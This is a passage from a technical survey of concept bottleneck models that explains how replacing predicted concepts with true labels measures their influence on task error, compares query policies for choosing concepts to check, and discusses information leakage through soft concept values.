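If we correct only B, the model's input contains a true B and a false A, and it classifies all five patients as severe. If we correct only A, the input contains neither group and the predictions stay right. If we correct both, the input contains only B and the predictions are also right.

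| | None | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the original example | 20 | 14 | 18 | 2 |
| Errors after changing five patients | 20 | 14 | 23 | 2 |

The influence of B alone drops from 2 to −3, so replacing only B's predicted concepts with true labels now increases the model's error. There is no leakage, because the model uses only present-or-absent concept values, and the label predictor applies the same rule as before. Verghese and colleagues call such an increase in error "intervention harm" and find it in trained models, where it can also have other causes.

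The influence of B last is still 12, because the false A has already been replaced before B is. B's Shapley value falls from 7 to 4.5 and A's rises from 11 to 13.5. The five new patients therefore shift 2.5 errors of influence from B to A, even though the model never misdiagnosed them. If a group has a negative influence when replaced alone, that is a reason to test it together with other groups before blaming the labels or the label predictor.

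### Earlier uses in vision systems

Long before 2020, researchers were replacing parts of a system with correct answers to find out which part to improve. Parikh and Zitnick (2011) did this in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* with a program that finds people in photographs. The program detects body parts, checks whether their positions fit together, and removes duplicate detections. People recruited online took over these steps in various combinations. In one task, they saw small patches of an image and decided whether each showed a head, a foot, another part or no person at all.

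Parikh and Zitnick scored the results by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On the harder of two photo collections, having people detect the parts raised AP by up to 0.24. Having them remove duplicates and use the context of the whole image raised it by up to 0.15, while having them judge how the parts fit together made no consistent difference. Parikh and Zitnick measured each step in several versions of the system and averaged the gains, which is similar to computing a Shapley value. They warn that judging how the parts fit together could matter more when the part detector is weaker.

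In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, the same two researchers add that the human must receive exactly the information that the replaced component received. Otherwise the gain may come from extra information, which would make it weak evidence of how well the component did its job.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the best one. For 1,000 images, crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, the rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and other workers judged the new caption.

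| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But the comparison favors the reranker, because its output is the final caption, so correcting it comes close to correcting the answer.

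Nushi and colleagues also corrected the detector's objects and activities separately, so we can compute all three measures from their figures. Correcting only objects gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, correcting only activities gave 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%. Objects have an influence of 11.3 points when corrected alone and 10.9 when corrected last, with a Shapley value of 11.1. Activities have a slightly negative influence on all three measures, at −0.7 alone, −1.1 last and a Shapley value of −0.9.

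One reason is that the language model couldn't always use a correct activity, and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting an object can also make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. Still, the overall drop of 0.7 points from correcting activities is only seven captions in 1,000, so it could be due to chance.

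Researchers disagree about whether to correct errors separately or one after another. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) divide the mistakes of object detectors into six types and measure the effect of correcting each type alone. They criticise an older toolkit that corrects one type, keeps it corrected and moves on to the next, because this overstates the importance of whichever types come last. When they swapped two types in that sequence, false alarms on the background appeared far less important. They also argue that developers never eliminate one type of error completely before starting on another, so the later steps describe systems that will never exist.

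That's a good argument for using the influence alone to choose the next repair. It's a weaker argument against other measures, because the influence alone ignores errors that need two corrections, like those of the ten patients with both groups missed. Averaging over all orders counts those errors and doesn't depend on one arbitrary order.

Concept groups all enter the label predictor at the same time, so picking the earliest can't settle which of two groups gets the credit. The components of a pipeline do have a natural order, and two papers use it to find faults. *SmartANN* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses programs that search large databases for similar items. It goes through eight stages from first to last and replaces each faulty one before testing the next, since an early fault can hide a later one. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks for the root cause of a language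 model's failed reasoning, which it defines as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to a right answer once the model has redone the later steps.

### Influence compared with frequency, weight and sensitivity

Easier measurements, such as how often the encoder gets a group wrong, can be poor estimates of the group's influence. In the original example, the model is wrong about B twice as often as about A, yet A has more influence on every measure. Twenty of B's 32 errors are in patients who don't have A, and their diagnosis is the same with or without B.

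*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) found a similar gap in two real detectors. Confusion with the background made up between 9% and 24% of the most confident false alarms for animals and vehicles. Removing all of these errors would raise AP by only about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles.

A less accurate component can be more useful to the whole system than a more accurate one. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), researchers used people in place of parts of a system that identifies the objects, regions and type of a scene. People labelled image segments correctly only 72.2% of the time, substantially worse than the machine, but their labels still improved the whole system. The researchers retrained the system after each replacement, so it could learn to use the human labels. This makes the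 result less direct evidence about test-time substitution, where the model stays the same.

The size of a concept's weight is also a poor guide. Suppose the label predictor is linear, with score $s = b + \sum_j w_j \hat{c}_j$. When we replace the concepts in $S$, all the other terms stay the same and drop out of the difference:

$$s_S - s = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\,(c_j - \hat{c}_j)$$

Correcting a concept changes the score by the concept's weight times the encoder's error. Correcting a present concept with a weight of 4 and a prediction of 0.95 raises the score by only 0.2, while correcting one with a weight of 1 and a prediction of 0.1 raises it by 0.9.

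Even a large change in the score may not reduce the task error. If the score is itself the answer, as in a knee model with a linear label predictor, let $e = y - s$ be the error before substitution and $\Delta_G$ the change in score from correcting group $G$. The squared error goes from $e^2$ to $(e - \Delta_G)^2$, so it falls by

$$e^2 - (e - \Delta_G)^2 = \Delta_G\,(2e - \Delta_G)$$

Correcting $G$ therefore helps only if it moves the score in the right direction and by less than twice the original error. The average of this expression over all cases is the influence of $G$ alone. The Shapley value has the same form, with the change from full substitution as the last term:

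$$\phi_G = \text{average of } \Delta_G\,(2e - \Delta_{\text{all}})$$

Exact Shapley values for a linear model with squared error can therefore be computed without trying every set. Concept errors can cancel even in a linear model. If one error adds half a grade and another subtracts half a grade, the final grade can be right, and correcting only one of the two concepts then makes it wrong by half a grade.

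Sensitivity is how much the answer changes when someone switches a concept on and off. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define it for a classifier $f$ that takes an image $I$:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

The $do$ notation means making the concept present or absent in the picture while leaving everything else the same. Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Its classification stayed the same when only the colour changed, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, a method based on correlation, wrongly gave colour an importance of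 1.0.

This definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, an assumption that fails for mutually exclusive concepts such as two colours of the same wing. Ordinary photographs are also hard to edit exactly, so Goyal and colleagues approximate the edit with an image-generating model.

CaCE and influence differ in two ways. CaCE changes the picture, so its effect passes through the whole network, while oracle substitution changes the predicted value inside the model. CaCE also compares "present" with "absent" without reference to the true answer, whereas influence is calculated by counting the errors that result from using the predicted value instead of the true one.

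We can see the second difference in the original example by switching the model's predicted values on and off. Suppose half of the 60 patients whom the model gets right throughout have both groups and half have neither. Switching A changes the diagnosis of the 36 patients whom the model predicts to have B, and switching B changes 32 diagnoses. With a perfect encoder, these numbers rise to 68 and 48, but the influence of both groups falls to zero because there are no concept errors to correct.

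Hoiem and colleagues also separate sensitivity from possible gain. Sensitivity is the difference between a detector's scores on the easiest and hardest kinds of object, and possible gain is the difference between its score on the easiest kind and its overall score. For one detector, a version of AP adjusted for the number of objects ranged from 0.356 on the easiest level of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) to 0.098 on the hardest. Its overall score was 0.302, so handling every level as well as the easiest would add only about 0.05, because heavily hidden objects are hard to detect but rare.

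Sensitivity is still useful for deciding which concepts to check. Skirzyński and colleagues correct the concepts that the answer responds to most strongly, since correcting these is most likely to change the answer. But even a concept with a strong effect on the answer has no influence if the model already predicts it correctly.

### Uncertainty and the choice of test data

An influence measured on a limited number of cases may be partly due to chance. Comparing the same cases with and without the substitution is the best way to reduce this uncertainty. The influence is then the average, over all cases, of the loss before substitution minus the loss after it. For right-or-wrong answers, this average equals the share of all cases that the substitution fixes minus the share that it breaks. The correction and damage rates that Shi and colleagues report can't be subtracted in this way, because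 the correction rate is a share of the originally wrong answers and the damage rate is a share of the originally right ones.

In the original example, correcting A alone fixes six patients and breaks none. The standard error of the paired difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval around the gain of 6 points runs from roughly 1 to 11. If the error rates of 20% and 14% had come from two separate sets of 100 patients, the interval would run from about −4 to 16, and we couldn't rule out that the correction did nothing. In the version with cancelling errors, correcting B alone fixes two patients and breaks five. The paired interval for the gain runs from about −8 to 2, so 100 patients are too few to establish that the correction does harm on average.

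A bootstrap gives such intervals without a formula for the standard error, which is convenient for Shapley values. The experimenter draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, and recomputes every $R(S)$ on that same new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same repetitions show how often A ranks above B. If some cases are related, the experimenter should draw them together. The knee dataset has about nine data points per patient, so drawing them one by one would treat several x-rays of the same person as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

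Resampling patients shows how much the result depends on the test cases, but the experimenter has to repeat the training to find out whether a newly trained copy of the model would behave the same way. Alzahrani repeats the whole experiment with different random seeds and computes the intervals over those runs. In one experiment, six runs were enough to show that correcting two of the generator's outputs together improved the Sharpe ratio, by 0.221 ± 0.160. An estimated 55% of the gain from full repair came from interactions between the outputs, but the interval for that share included zero, so six runs were too few to show that the gain depended on correcting the outputs together.

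Choosing the most influential group introduces another error, because the group that ranks highest in a sample often does so partly by chance. Suppose 28 groups have no influence, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of one percentage point. The highest estimate will still be about 2 points on average. If the experimenter reports the gain from the same cases used to rank the groups, that gain will include this chance error.

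The remedy is to rank the groups on one set of cases and measure the gain on another, with no patient in both. Koh and colleagues did this for the knee x-rays, using validation data to fix the order of the concepts and a separate test set to measure the errors. For the birds, they corrected the groups in random order because researchers usually retrain the bird model on the training and validation images together, which leaves no unused images for ranking.

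## Finding the concept errors that matter most

Replacing predicted concepts with labels is useful both for diagnosis and for choosing which concept a person should check next. In diagnosis, a developer has labels for a whole dataset and can use influence to measure directly which concept groups cause most of the task error. A query policy picks a concept to check in one new case without labels, so it has to estimate which label would help before anyone has supplied it.

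The two can rank the same concepts differently. Suppose a model grades a knee as severe only if it detects both a bone spur and a narrowed joint. It detects both in all 100 x-rays of a test set, and its probabilities are accurate, so a finding with a probability of 0.6 is present 60% of the time.

| X-rays | Probability of spur | Probability of narrowing | Grades wrong because of spur | Grades wrong because of narrowing |
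|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 blurry | 0.6 | Near 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 badly angled | Near 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 clear | Near 1 | Near 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the spur predictions fixes 12 wrong grades and correcting the narrowing predictions fixes 4, so spurs rank first in a diagnosis of the model's errors. But if a new x-ray is badly angled, a person should check the narrowing, because the spur prediction is already almost certain. Checking spurs on every x-ray takes 100 questions and corrects 12 grades, while checking only the findings with a predicted probability of 0.6 takes 40 questions and corrects all 16 wrong grades.

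Diagnosis can also find errors that a query policy misses. Suppose the test set has 20 more x-rays in which a metal implant causes the encoder to predict a nonexistent spur with probability 0.99. The labels reveal these errors, and the influence of spurs rises to 32. A policy that selects uncertain findings would never select the spurs in these x-rays.

### The first results

Koh and colleagues used validation data to choose the order in which to correct concepts for the knee x-rays. They corrected each concept on its own and ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grades improved. Correcting just the first two concepts in every test x-ray cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3, which removes roughly half of the average squared error.

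Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues saw the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone. They say showing this would take studies with people.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the knee intervention order as starting with the concepts the model predicts worst. That conflicts with the appendix of the 2020 paper, and the two orders can differ because frequent errors may have little influence on the final prediction.

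Sorting concepts by influence alone can waste questions, because two concepts whose corrections fix the same answers both rank near the top. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) tested a greedy order that avoids this by measuring the remaining concepts again after each choice, with the chosen ones already corrected. A greedy order can still miss two concepts that help only when corrected together.

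In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected groups of concepts in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They point out that many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually present such results as an intervention curve, which plots task error against the number of groups replaced. If $S_k$ contains the first $k$ groups in some order, the height of the curve at $k$ is $R(S_k)$, and the fall at that step is

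$$R(S_{k-1}) - R(S_k)$$

This is the influence of the $k$-th group given that all the earlier ones are already correct. It equals the group's influence alone only at the first step, and its influence last only at the final step. The earlier example with groups A and B gives three different curves for the same model:

| Order | No groups replaced | One group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 errors | 14 | 2 |
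| B, then A | 20 errors | 18 | 2 |
| Random for each patient | 20 errors | 16 on average | 2 |

All three start at the model's ordinary error and end at the error that remains after full substitution. Between those points, the curve depends on the order in which concepts are replaced. In the first row, replacing B reduces the error more than replacing A, even though A has more influence on every measure.

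A random-order curve can't identify important groups, because each step averages over all of them. Its shape does reflect how the errors combine. Here the curve falls by 4 and then by 14, because ten patients need both corrections. If a random-order curve falls steeply and then flattens, the early corrections have usually repaired answers that later ones could also have repaired. The same shape is less informative in a curve that starts with the most influential groups, because that curve tends to flatten anyway.

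When a policy chooses which concept groups to replace separately for each image, the point on the curve for "five groups replaced" combines many different sets of five. The curve measures how well the policy works, but it doesn't show which groups cause the most error over the dataset. Counting how often the policy selects each group doesn't show this either, since the policy may often select a group whose predicted concepts were already correct.

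### Six rules for choosing a concept

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared six ways of scoring concepts, replacing the highest-scoring concept first. In the table, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's current answer, given as a probability for each class. The answers with concept $i$ set to absent and present are $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$. Entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and divergence $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last column counts passes through the label predictor $f$ for a model with $k$ concepts.

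| Rule | Score | Needs the true label? | Passes through $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number from 0 to 1 | No | 1 |
| Uncertainty of the concept | $H(\hat{p}_i)$ | No | 1 |
| Loss on the concept | $\lvert \hat{p}_i - c_i \rvert$ | Yes | 1 |
| Contribution to the answer | $\sum_j \lvert \hat{p}_i \, \partial f_j / \partial \hat{p}_i \rvert$ | No | 3 |
| Expected change in the answer | $(1-\hat{p}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \Vert \hat{y}) + \hat{p}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \Vert \hat{y})$ | No | $2k+2$ |
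| Expected fall in uncertainty | $H(\hat{y}) - (1-\hat{p}_i)\, H(\hat{y}_{i=0}) - \hat{p}_i\, H(\hat{y}_{i=1})$ | No | $2k+2$ |

The last formula follows the paper's description in words. The printed version has the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concepts first.

Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of severe arthritis in a knee, and a person can check one of two findings. The model gives bone hardening a probability of 0.5, but checking it would barely change the prediction, which would be 68% if hardening is absent and 72% if it is present. The model gives narrowing a probability of 0.8, and the prediction would be 10% if narrowing is absent and 85% if it is present. The uncertainty rule selects hardening, which scores 0.69 to narrowing's 0.50, while the expected-change rule selects narrowing, which scores 0.208 to hardening's 0.001.

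In this example, the expected fall in uncertainty gives the same two scores as the expected change. This happens whenever the current answer is the weighted average of the two possible answers, as it is here ($0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 85\% = 70\%$). A trained network's answer needn't be that average, so the two rules can give different scores. If a model gives a wrong grade a probability of 99%, a correction that lowers it to 50% changes the answer a lot but makes it more uncertain, which lowers the concept's score under the uncertainty rule.

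The contribution rule multiplies by $\hat{p}_i$, so a concept with a predicted probability near zero gets a score near zero, however strongly the answer depends on it. The rule will therefore rarely select a bone spur that the encoder has missed.

### How much the rules gained

The researchers tested the rules on the CUB bird images, on artificial data and on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs that doctors labelled with clinical concepts. The SkinCon model used 22 of those concepts to predict whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Almost every rule beat random order on all three datasets. The loss rule did exceptionally well, but nobody can use it on a new case because it needs the labels the person is supposed to supply.

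On the bird data, halving the task error required correcting 43 individual attributes, such as "black wing", in random order but only 12 with the uncertainty rule. When the researchers corrected whole groups of attributes, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. Random order therefore needed about 1.6 times as many corrections as the uncertainty rule, down from about 3.6 times, and the contribution rule no longer beat random order. The researchers suspect that this was partly because they scored each group by the average of its members' scores. A group with one very uncertain colour can have a low average uncertainty if the model has confidently ruled out many other colours.

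On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but by a smaller margin. The error was still near 29% after all the concepts had their true labels, so no order of replacement could have made the final error much lower.

Computing the scores takes much less time than asking a person to label a concept. On the bird dataset, one pass through the encoder took about 18.7 milliseconds and one pass through the label predictor about 0.03 milliseconds, while a person took about 0.7 seconds per concept. With 112 concepts, the two rules that need the most computation require 226 passes through the label predictor, or about 7 milliseconds. The expected-change rule tended to start with concepts that people took longer to label, so counting questions somewhat understates how much of a person's time it requires.

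No rule was best in every setting. On artificial data with very noisy inputs, the uncertainty rule did worse than the others, probably because uncertain predictions were no longer the ones most likely to be wrong. The rule based on the expected fall in uncertainty did worse than random order when no two classes had similar concepts, and also on bird models with sequential or joint training. But it was the best rule that needs no labels when the classes came in groups of ten and those within a group differed in only a few concepts.

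A policy can choose which cases to correct as well as which concepts. When all the images shared one budget of corrections, so that difficult images could receive more, most rules did better than when each image received the same number.

### Policies that adapt or learn

Chauhan and colleagues combine several considerations in one policy, called CooP. For each concept that nobody has checked yet, it computes

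$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, H(\hat{p}_i) + \beta\, \Big| \mathbb{E}_v\big[\hat{y}_{\text{top}} \mid c_i = v\big] - \hat{y}_{\text{top}} \Big| - \gamma\, q_i$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\text{top}}$ is the probability of the model's current top answer, the average is over the concept's possible values $v$, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking for the concept's label. The three terms are on a common scale, and their weights are chosen using validation data. After each reply, the policy rescores the remaining concepts.

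As written, the middle term allows possible increases and decreases in the predicted probability to cancel out. In the knee example, the average prediction after checking the narrowing is 70%, the same as before, so the term is zero even though the reply could change the prediction completely. The term still helped in practice. On the bird data, uncertainty alone and the middle term alone each beat the fixed greedy order, and combining them beat either one alone.

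CooP also beat random and greedy order on the knee x-rays and on CheXpert, a large set of chest x-rays with 13 findings. The size of the gain is unclear because the abstract reports 5–10% after five questions, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. On the chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues set the cost at 1 for easy findings, 3 for moderately difficult and 10 for very difficult ones. Including these costs in the score gave better predictions for the same total cost.

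Some of CooP's advantage over simpler rules on the bird data may disappear with real users. In one example, where the bird's wings are closed, the greedy order begins with visible features such as the bill, while CooP selects the wing shape and the colour under the tail, which is in shadow. The oracle can supply both because the labels are set for the whole species, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to answer.

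Chauhan and colleagues also ran an oracle policy called Skyline, which uses the true answer to pick the concept whose label helps most. It did noticeably better than CooP, so there is room for better policies. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that CooP can fall short because a large change in the probability of the current answer doesn't necessarily move the model towards the right one.

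Their own model, IntCEM, learns its policy during training. It extends the concept embedding model with a small network that reads the current concept vectors and the list of corrected concepts, then outputs a probability for each possible next choice. Each training step has four parts:

1. Correct a random quarter of the concepts, on average.
2. Let the policy choose a few more, one at a time, and correct those too.
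3. Penalise wrong answers before and after these extra corrections, with a heavier penalty afterwards.
4. Penalise the policy wherever its choice differs from Skyline's.

During training, the true answers are available, so the policy can imitate Skyline and then work without labels on new cases. Its choices were as good as CooP's or better, and it ran up to about twice as fast. A policy that learned to imitate Skyline only after the rest of the model had finished training did worse.

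Much of IntCEM's gain comes from training that makes the model respond more strongly to corrections of any kind, rather than from choosing better concepts. After many corrections in random order, IntCEM was more accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model whose corrections Skyline had chosen. Its steep intervention curve, like those of the networks that Laguna and colleagues retrained, is therefore poor evidence about which concept errors mattered in a model without this training.

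Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose combinations of concepts to check instead of single ones. They train a set of small decision trees, called FIGS-BD, to imitate the label predictor. For the birds there are 30 trees, and each follows a path through at most three yes-or-no concepts, then adjusts the score of every species. If a tree raises some species' scores much more than others, the concepts on its path matter for telling those species apart. The policy ranks the trees by the variance of their contributions across species, and a person checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path.

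This ranking improved accuracy faster than random order or a ranking based on the linear weights when the original linear label predictor still made the predictions. Shen and colleagues tested it on CUB and on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against a different background at test time. When the trees made the predictions instead, they needed seven sets of corrections on TravelingBirds to reach the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30. The comparison also favours the trees because they received plain yes-or-no values, while the linear model received the awkward percentile values for logits.

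Three doctoral students labelled the concepts in a small number of news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. In one review, the diner praised everything but asked for quieter music, and the model predicted five stars instead of four. It had relied on the concept "Customer Expectations", which the review didn't mention. The tree-based policy included this concept in its first set, and correcting it fixed the rating. No other ranking led to the right rating. Across the texts, the policy needed fewer rounds of correction and left fewer errors unfixed. Because the model had misclassified all of the texts, the test doesn't show how often the same corrections would make a correct prediction wrong. Shen and colleagues didn't compare their method with CooP or the uncertainty rule.

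*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* returns to a fixed order. Before training, it builds a list of concepts one at a time, each time adding the concept with the highest value of

$$I(c_i; y) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} I(c_i; c_j)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $S$ contains the concepts already on the list. The score is high for concepts that add information about the answer beyond what earlier concepts provide. The model then learns several label predictors, which use the first 8, 16, 24 or more concepts on the list.

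On the bird dataset, accuracy reached 88.7% after the first 16 attributes were corrected and 98.5% after 32. The same corrections gave 83.0% and 91.9% with the label predictor that uses all 112 attributes, so some of the gain comes from the smaller predictors rather than the order. The list beat random order, the main comparison, on all three datasets. But ranking the attributes by the total size of their weights in a trained label predictor gave nearly the same intervention curve as the list.

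The result on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is doubtful. The model predicts whether a face is labeled "Attractive", and its accuracy became almost perfect after three corrections. But "Attractive" is also first in the published ranking of concepts, so if the experiment used that ranking, the first correction supplied the label the model was supposed to predict.

The paper also proves that the expected number of checks can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of concepts. The proof assumes that errors become rapidly less likely to need corrections further down the list. If each level of the list is twice as long as the one before, the share of errors that need each further level must fall by at least half, which means a rate of 0.5 or less. The rate fitted on the birds is 0.96. If that rate applies to levels, the paper's formula implies that the expected number of checks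 grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts.

This ordering can't replace a diagnosis of which concept errors matter most, because it doesn't depend on the encoder's mistakes. It can rank a wing colour highly even if the encoder always predicts that colour correctly.

### What a short list tells a developer

A developer who has measured influence can check whether a few concept groups account for most of the removable error. Suppose a bird model has 24% error. Correcting three groups lowers it to 10%, and correcting all 28 lowers it to 5%. The three groups then account for 14 of the 19 percentage points that correct concepts can remove. The developer should measure the three together instead of adding up their separate influences. If correcting the best three groups had lowered the error only to 20%, the developer would not have found a short list worth concentrating on.

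The list shows where to look, but not why the encoder fails there. To find out why, the developer can go through the cases whose answers change when a concept group gets its true labels. In the knee example, spurs top the list with 32 wrong grades. Looking at those x-rays would show that 12 are blurry and 20 contain a metal implant, so sharper images wouldn't help with the implant cases.

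## Whether concepts carry only the information they name

Suppose that correcting the wing-colour concepts lowers a bird model's error by four points. We can attribute that drop to mistakes about wing colour only if the label predictor $f$ gets information about wing colour solely from the values the experimenter replaces, and those values carry no other information. Trained models often violate both conditions.

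The predicted values that labels replace can carry information beyond the concept they name. Crows and ravens both have black wings, but in a made-up model the encoder's probability for "black wing" is about 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, and $f$ has learned to separate the species by this difference. The true label is 1 for both, so replacing the prediction with the label makes $f$ classify ravens as crows, even though the model was right about their wings. The table shows the number of wrong answers among 100 birds, and includes the rounded-prediction control of Skirzyński and colleagues.

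| Birds | Predicted "black wing" | Wrong before any edit | Wrong with rounded predictions | Wrong with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 crows | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 crows in shadow | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 ravens | 0.85 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 34 sparrows | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **10** | **16** | **6** |

Replacing the predicted wing concept with its label fixed the ten wrong answers caused by mistakes about wings, but it broke six others by erasing the difference between crows and ravens. The concept's measured influence is therefore only 10 − 6 = 4. Rounding the predictions erases the same difference without correcting any mistakes, which leaves 16 wrong answers. Using labels instead of rounded predictions reduces these to 6, and this drop of ten measures the benefit of correct labels alone.

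A residual path can instead make the influence too small, because it can still carry evidence about a concept after the concept is corrected. Suppose poor light makes the black wings of 20 birds look brown, both in the encoder's output and in the residual path. The experimenter writes "black" into the concept for all 20, but only six answers become right. The influence is then 6, although the model would have got all 20 right if the wings had looked black.

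### Completeness and two kinds of leakage

Entropy $H$ and mutual information $I$, which some of the query policies also use, make these ideas precise. The conditional form $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the amount by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$ for someone who already knows $C$. A set of concepts is complete if

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$$

In words, someone who knows all the true concepts can learn nothing more about the answer from the image.

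*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of an incomplete set of concepts with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which biopsy concepts such as tumour grade don't cover. The model can learn to adjust its tumour-grade value to signal spread, so a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that signal.

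They define one score for each kind of leakage. Leakage about the task is the extra information that a predicted concept gives about the answer, compared with its true label:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the bird example, the label "black wing" can't separate crows from ravens but the predicted probability can, so this score is positive. Leakage between concepts means that two predicted values tell more about each other than their labels do:

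$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad N(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

Here $N$ is the mutual information scaled by the two entropies. Black wings and black tails often occur together, so some shared information is legitimate, and subtracting $N(c_i, c_j)$ removes it. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A negative difference counts as zero because it indicates a poorly predicted concept rather than leakage.

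### How extra information gets in

Joint training encourages the encoder to put extra information in the concepts because this improves the final prediction. But leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without the final labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained an encoder to output the probabilities of "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A label predictor trained on the two probabilities still got this right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities reflect how closely an image matches the encoder's representation of a 4 or a 5, and therefore carry information about which digit it is.

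Even meaningless concepts can predict the task label. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images at random and used the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, soft values predicted odd or even with 92.4% accuracy, and yes-or-no labels with 78.3%. The 78.3% isn't leakage by the definitions above, because the labels themselves contain that information, but it shows that high accuracy from hard concepts doesn't prove the concepts are relevant.

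Their most useful experiment for diagnosis has three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. They gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but the third decides it when they disagree, so the best possible accuracy from the two labels is 75%. The model exceeded 90%, and each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75 (chance is 0.5). Replacing both values with true labels would leave $f$ with only the two concepts, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%. The total influence would then be at least 15 points below zero, even though every edit was correct.

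Mahinpei and colleagues added a separate unit, with no label, for the missing information. This third unit didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and the two named values still predicted that concept with an AUROC of almost 0.7.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten findings as a concept. If the concept carries only that finding, the model should perform about as well as a predictor given the finding's true label. The table gives the typical error, in grades.

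| Model | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels, no encoder | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

In the joint model, a single number meant to represent one bone spur predicts the grade almost as well as all ten numbers do. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that joint training imposes no bottleneck, and that the other two schemes stay close to the true labels. But in the sequential results, the error for nine of the ten findings was lower than with the true label, by up to 0.09 grades. This fits the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found without joint training.

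Replacing all ten predicted findings with their true labels cuts the independent model's error from 0.44 to 0.16 (last column). The ten findings therefore come close to determining the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affect each bird concept. The "wing pattern" maps covered the whole bird, and the "leg colour" maps missed the leg. The researchers warn that the mapping methods may not suit these models. Still, every bird of a species in the dataset has the same labels, so an encoder trained on it can predict all of them just by recognising the species, without relying on the wing to predict its pattern.

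### Measuring leakage in a trained model

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage through all the concepts at once:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

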